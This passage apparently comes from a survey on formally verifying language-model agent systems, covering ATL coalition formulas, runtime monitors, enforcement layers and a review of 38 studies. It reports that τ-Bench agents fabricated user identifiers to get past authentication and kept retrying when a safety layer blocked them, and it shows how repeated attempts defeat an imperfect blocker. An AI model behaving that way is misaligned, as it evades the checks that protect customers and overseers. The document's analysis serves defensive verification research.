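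*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) extends ATL to this case by counting agents instead of naming them. Its formulas can state that n controllable agents can ensure a goal against at most m uncontrollable ones, where n and m may be fixed numbers or quantified variables. The numbers of agents can change at every step. The next state depends only on how many agents make each move, through conditions such as "approvals outnumber holds". The paper also gives an algorithm for checking formulas against finite models.

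Suppose that any number of reviewers can join the running example, and compare two voting rules for a poisoned request:

| The request takes effect if | n controllable reviewers can prevent breach against m others |
|---|---|
| Approvals outnumber holds | if n is at least m |
| Someone approves and nobody holds | if n is at least 1, whatever m is |

Under majority voting, anyone who can register enough agents controls the outcome. A veto still works however many agents join, but a single hostile newcomer with a veto can block every request. A deployment that admits outside agents should therefore either give the programmed gate a veto or make registration a move that the gate controls.

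The counting method requires that all agents have the same moves available and that it doesn't matter which agent makes which move. This suits a vote, but not a system in which only one agent holds the password to the bank account. Giving agents individual identities often makes even simple properties undecidable when the number of agents is unbounded.

If the guarantee rests on a single gate, there are two ways around this. The first is to treat all the gate's opponents as one coalition. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025) does this to turn a game between one player and arbitrarily many opponents into a two-player game. The second is to fix the gate's code, after which ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬breach is an ordinary safety property. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) checks properties of this kind for unlimited numbers of agents of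 several types. It doesn't cover strategic abilities, but they aren't needed here because the gate's strategy is already fixed.

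## What has been checked on language-model agent systems

Formal work on language-model agents has so far mostly concerned what a single agent does, not what a group can guarantee. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, checking and enforcing safety properties for such agents. Thirteen of the studies use temporal logic. Two verify systems with several agents, and neither uses ATL, ATL\* or a game-theoretic solution concept such as Nash equilibrium.

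This finding covers only the 38 studies, and the search that found them was incomplete. In September 2026 three of the review's authors screened 37 results from a repeat search and agreed on 11 relevant papers that the review did not include. One of these, published after the original search, presents the English-to-ATL translator described earlier. The translator uses a language model to write coalition formulas, which is different from checking a system made of language models.

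### The two studies with several agents

In one of the two studies, a language model assigns tasks to robots in a factory. The study combines the robots into a single automaton and checks each assignment against LTL formulas, for example that robots don't collide and that tasks happen in the right order. The other study places a language model inside a finite-state machine, as a component that may return any output. Its specifications cover memory, tool calls, the use of skills and the points at which a human must confirm an action. Dantas and colleagues describe its logic as LTL in one place and CTL in another, but neither logic has a coalition operator. They also put the study among the 12 with a high risk of bias, a group whose weaknesses include thin evaluation in a single domain.

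Treating the language model as a component that may return anything puts it outside the coalition, as in the previous section. Once the programmers have fixed the harness's code, the formula to check is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬breach, which ordinary temporal logic can express.

A coalition formula is more useful earlier, while the designer is still deciding which checks to build. A failed LTL check shows that a bad run exists, but not whether a gate could have prevented it. In the factory, the LTL check covers robots that carry out their assignments. Checking whether two robots could still avoid a collision if a third stopped following its assignment would require a coalition formula such as ⟨⟨robot₁, robot₂⟩⟩G ¬collision.

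### Whether undecidability rules out ATL

Dantas and colleagues point out that checking ATL is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall. They call this the realistic case, because language-model agents don't observe one another's reasoning. However, their table of verification complexity lists ATL with imperfect information as "undecidable", without the memory condition. This overstates the difficulty, because the problem is decidable for memoryless strategies, as an earlier section explained.

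The undecidability result also requires at least two coalition members with partial views. The outsiders' views don't matter, because the formula already covers every move they could make. In the payments assistant, the only coalition member is the programmed gate r, so the result doesn't apply even if the gate has a partial view and remembers everything. It would apply if two gates with different information had to coordinate and the designer allowed them unlimited memory.

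Another entry in the same table understates the time needed to check ATL under perfect information, giving it as polynomial in the number of agents. The time is polynomial in the number of transitions, which can double with every additional agent that has two moves.

### Translation and blocking

Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the main bottleneck. Their evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Without worked examples, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its output was semantically correct. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. The benchmark's own equivalence check compared each output with a reference.

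These percentages don't carry over to other languages, and newer models may do better. For LTL, the review cites a tool that was 44.4% accurate on its own and 86.1% accurate when a user helped resolve ambiguities, but the review warns against comparing these figures with those for PDDL. The large gap between valid and correct output matters more here than the exact figures. It is the same problem as the well-formed but wrong coalition formulas described earlier.

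The review's other main finding comes from a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out customers' transactions under written rules. A safety layer blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. According to the review, this was mainly because agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication and kept trying new ones when the safety layer blocked them.

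A blocking rate below 100% does not guarantee safety over a whole task. If the layer caught each unsafe attempt independently with a probability of 94%, an agent that made ten attempts would get at least one through with a probability of 46%. Even perfect blocking would guarantee only G ¬breach. Completing tasks also depends on the earlier fairness assumption about w, which needs to be tested because these agents often failed to make a permitted call.

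A gate that checks only the format of an identifier can't distinguish an invented account number from a real one. Dantas and colleagues propose comparing each identifier with a list of valid ones, but they found no system that does this. In the terms used here, the comparison lets the gate observe more of the state, and so gives it more strategies.

The agents in the τ-Bench study ran on two fairly small open-weight models, and no one has replicated the result. Results from Agent-C, another system in the review, suggest that enforcement needn't make agents less useful. Agent-C replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. But the Agent-C study doesn't report how many tasks were completed both safely and correctly, so its results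 aren't directly comparable with those of the τ-Bench study.

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a method from medical research, to rate the certainty of nine principal claims. Seven, including the PDDL figures and the τ-Bench result, received the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. Even these ratings are generous, because each claim started at "High", whereas observational studies start at "Low" under GRADE's guidelines.

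### Thirty properties for a host agent

Allegrini and colleagues propose a model of the host agent, which organises the work, with 16 properties, and a model of the life cycle of a subtask, with 14. They derived both models from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents use tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents delegate tasks to one another. They list the models and properties as their contributions, but not the verification of a deployed system.

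The host-agent properties use CTL operators and don't mention coalitions, so they don't specify who is responsible for making each one true. For some of them the answer is fairly clear:

| Property | Formula | Who could ensure it |
|---|---|---|
| The host calls a tool or agent only after validating it | ∀G(call → validated) | The harness alone |
| A subtask starts only when those it depends on are complete | ∀G(start → dependencies_complete) | The harness alone |
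| Every call to another agent eventually gets a response | ∀G(call → ∀F response) | The other agent |
| It is always possible to reach a state in which the host replies | ∃F reply | Possibly only all the agents together |

The formulas here are simplified, and the last column is an interpretation. Ordinary code can enforce the two properties about validation and dependencies. Allegrini and colleagues classify the property about responses from other agents as fairness. It is an assumption about outsiders, because an agent that belongs to another company may never answer, and the host cannot force it to.

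The formula for the last property is weaker than its description. ∃F reply requires only that some run from the starting state leads to a reply. "Always possible" would be ∀G ∃F reply, and even then the reply could depend on every external agent cooperating. The coalition version, ∀G⟨⟨harness⟩⟩F reply, removes that dependence, as the similar formula in the previous section does.

### Learning a model from a running agent

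*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a prototype that learns a model of an agent while it runs, rather than in advance. The prototype records the agent's tool calls, estimates how often each action leads from one state to another, and builds a Markov decision process from these estimates. After updates to the model, the model checker Storm computes probabilities and expected costs for properties in PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL. If a value crosses a threshold, the system can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

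The demonstration uses RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. It has 14 tools and moves between states such as "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Koohestani suggests monitoring the maximum probability of a successful fix and the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. A very high number of cycles could mean the agent is stuck in a loop. The article shows that the approach is feasible but doesn't measure how well it predicts failures.

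A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open, and a maximum probability is taken over all ways of choosing. A maximum success probability of 0.9 therefore means that the best possible choice of tools would succeed 90% of the time, but the agent may choose worse and succeed less often. In PATL terms, the maximum describes the ability of a coalition whose only member is the language model.

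The opposite problem arises with another property from the article, the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix. If the agent could keep reading files forever, this maximum is 1, however rarely it does so. To predict what the agent will do, the model would also have to include how often it chooses each tool. Adding these frequencies turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which doesn't describe what the agent is able to do. Its predictions would hold only while the agent and its inputs stayed the same.

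ProbGuard, from one of the 38 studies in the review, learns a Markov chain from past runs. In tests on autonomous driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the driving result as "Very Low" because it comes from a single study.

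Neither system models opponents with goals of their own. Koohestani names stochastic games and PRISM-games as future work for systems with several agents. PATL's coalition formulas would apply to those games.

### Whether language-model agents negotiate rationally

Rational verification assumes that agents pursue their goals competently. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested this assumption for agents that communicate over A2A. They wrote the rules of a bargaining protocol and an auction as constraints on messages, and built a layer that checks each message and can repair it before it reaches the other agent. They cite ATL\* as background but chose to check messages at run time instead of proving properties of the full state space.

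They used two language models, with 30 trials per condition:

| Test | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining in free conversation: agreement reached | about 97% | 93.3% |
| Bargaining under a structured protocol: agreement reached | 100% | 100% |
| Auction: item went to the bidder who valued it most | 100% | 100% |

Checking messages also made the outcomes vary less for both models. But in 30 trials, 97% and 93.3% correspond to one and two failures, so the improvement to 100% could easily be chance. Even with 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

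In this auction, bidding one's true valuation is never worse than any other bid, whatever the others do. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials, while the other usually bid close to its valuation but matched it exactly in only one trial.

In a standard single-item auction of this kind, any bid other than the bidder's exact valuation is a dominated strategy. The model that missed its exact valuation therefore violated even admissibility, the weak assumption that agents avoid dominated strategies. This did no visible harm, since the item still went to the right bidder every time, but a proof that covers only admissible strategies wouldn't have applied to these trials. Anyone using such a proof would have to allow for small deviations and recheck the assumption after replacing the language model.

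Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task in which three parties had to divide goods fairly. Only 4.2% of trials succeeded, and they report it as a failed experiment. The task could have provided evidence about coalitions, because with three parties two can cooperate against the third.

*No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) instead proposes checking what agents say for contradictions. The method translates an agent's statements into logical rules and combines them with the rules of the dialogue and the required properties. If a contradiction follows, the check fails. In the paper's example, an agent asserts that p supports q and that q supports r, but the specification requires that r not follow from p. The paper includes no experiments and no coalition property. An agent could also make consistent statements, pass the check,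 and then call the wrong tool.

### Earlier work on neural agents

Research on strategic abilities included neural networks before language-model agents became common. In 2020 Akintunde and colleagues studied agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and choose actions with conventional control logic. They checked properties written in a fragment of ATL whose formulas cover a limited number of steps, by translating the problem into mixed-integer linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem. They tested the method on a collision-avoidance system for several aircraft.

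This method analyses the network itself, so it can establish how the agent will respond to every input in a given range. Later methods for policies trained by reinforcement learning, including the turn-based method in the section on probabilities, instead query the policy in each state of a model. Neither approach transfers easily to a language model. Koohestani notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard and that exhaustive verification is infeasible at the size of modern language models. The remaining option is to verify the harness.

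### Checking before, during and instead of a run

Three approaches recur in this work, and they support different claims. For the payments assistant they look like this:

| Approach | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Check a model at design time | The gate has a strategy that prevents a breach, or its fixed code always prevents one | The model includes every move the outsiders have |
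| Monitor the system at run time | This run has or has not broken a rule so far | The monitor sees the relevant events |
| Enforce a restriction | A forbidden payment doesn't pass through the gate | The gate recognises it, and no other route exists |

**Design-time checking** is the only one of the three that covers runs nobody has observed. AgentProof, a tool described in the review by Dantas and colleagues, extracts a graph from agent workflows built in four common frameworks and checks it against safety rules. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. Checking took less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. The sample is small, but even simple checks can find real errors.

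Dantas and colleagues object that such tools need a finite workflow specified in advance, while many agents plan as they go. They report that existing systems verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that a language model can choose among roughly 100,000 tokens at each step, which makes exhaustive checking infeasible. This objection is serious for verifying plans but much less so for verifying a harness, because the harness distinguishes only a limited number of tool calls and a formula such as ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ¬breach covers runs of any length. The difficulty is then to write a complete list of moves.

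**Runtime monitoring** needs no such list, but it covers only runs that have happened, a limit Koohestani acknowledges. Coalition properties also depend on what agents could have done, which a log of states doesn't record. No log of states could distinguish the two switch games in the first section, for example. A monitor can show that a gate failed to prevent a breach, but determining whether the gate could have prevented it requires a model. The guardrails of Aminof and colleagues have such a model, since they compare each agent's moves with the strategies its specification permits.

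**Enforced restrictions** change the system instead of describing it. AgentSpec, also in the review, applies programmed rules to an agent's actions. In tests, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents in simulated households, and evaluating a rule took milliseconds. A guarantee would also require showing that the rules cover every harmful action and that the agent cannot bypass them.

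VeriGuard comes closest to combining the approaches. It generates a policy, verifies it before deployment and then uses it to filter the agent's actions, which resembles the two-step check of a gate in the previous section. VeriGuard uses theorem proving instead of solving a game, so it can show that this policy meets its specification, but a failed verification doesn't show that every possible gate would fail. A negative answer from an ATL model checker would show that no gate can work in the modelled system, so the designer would need to change the permissions rather than rewrite the policy.
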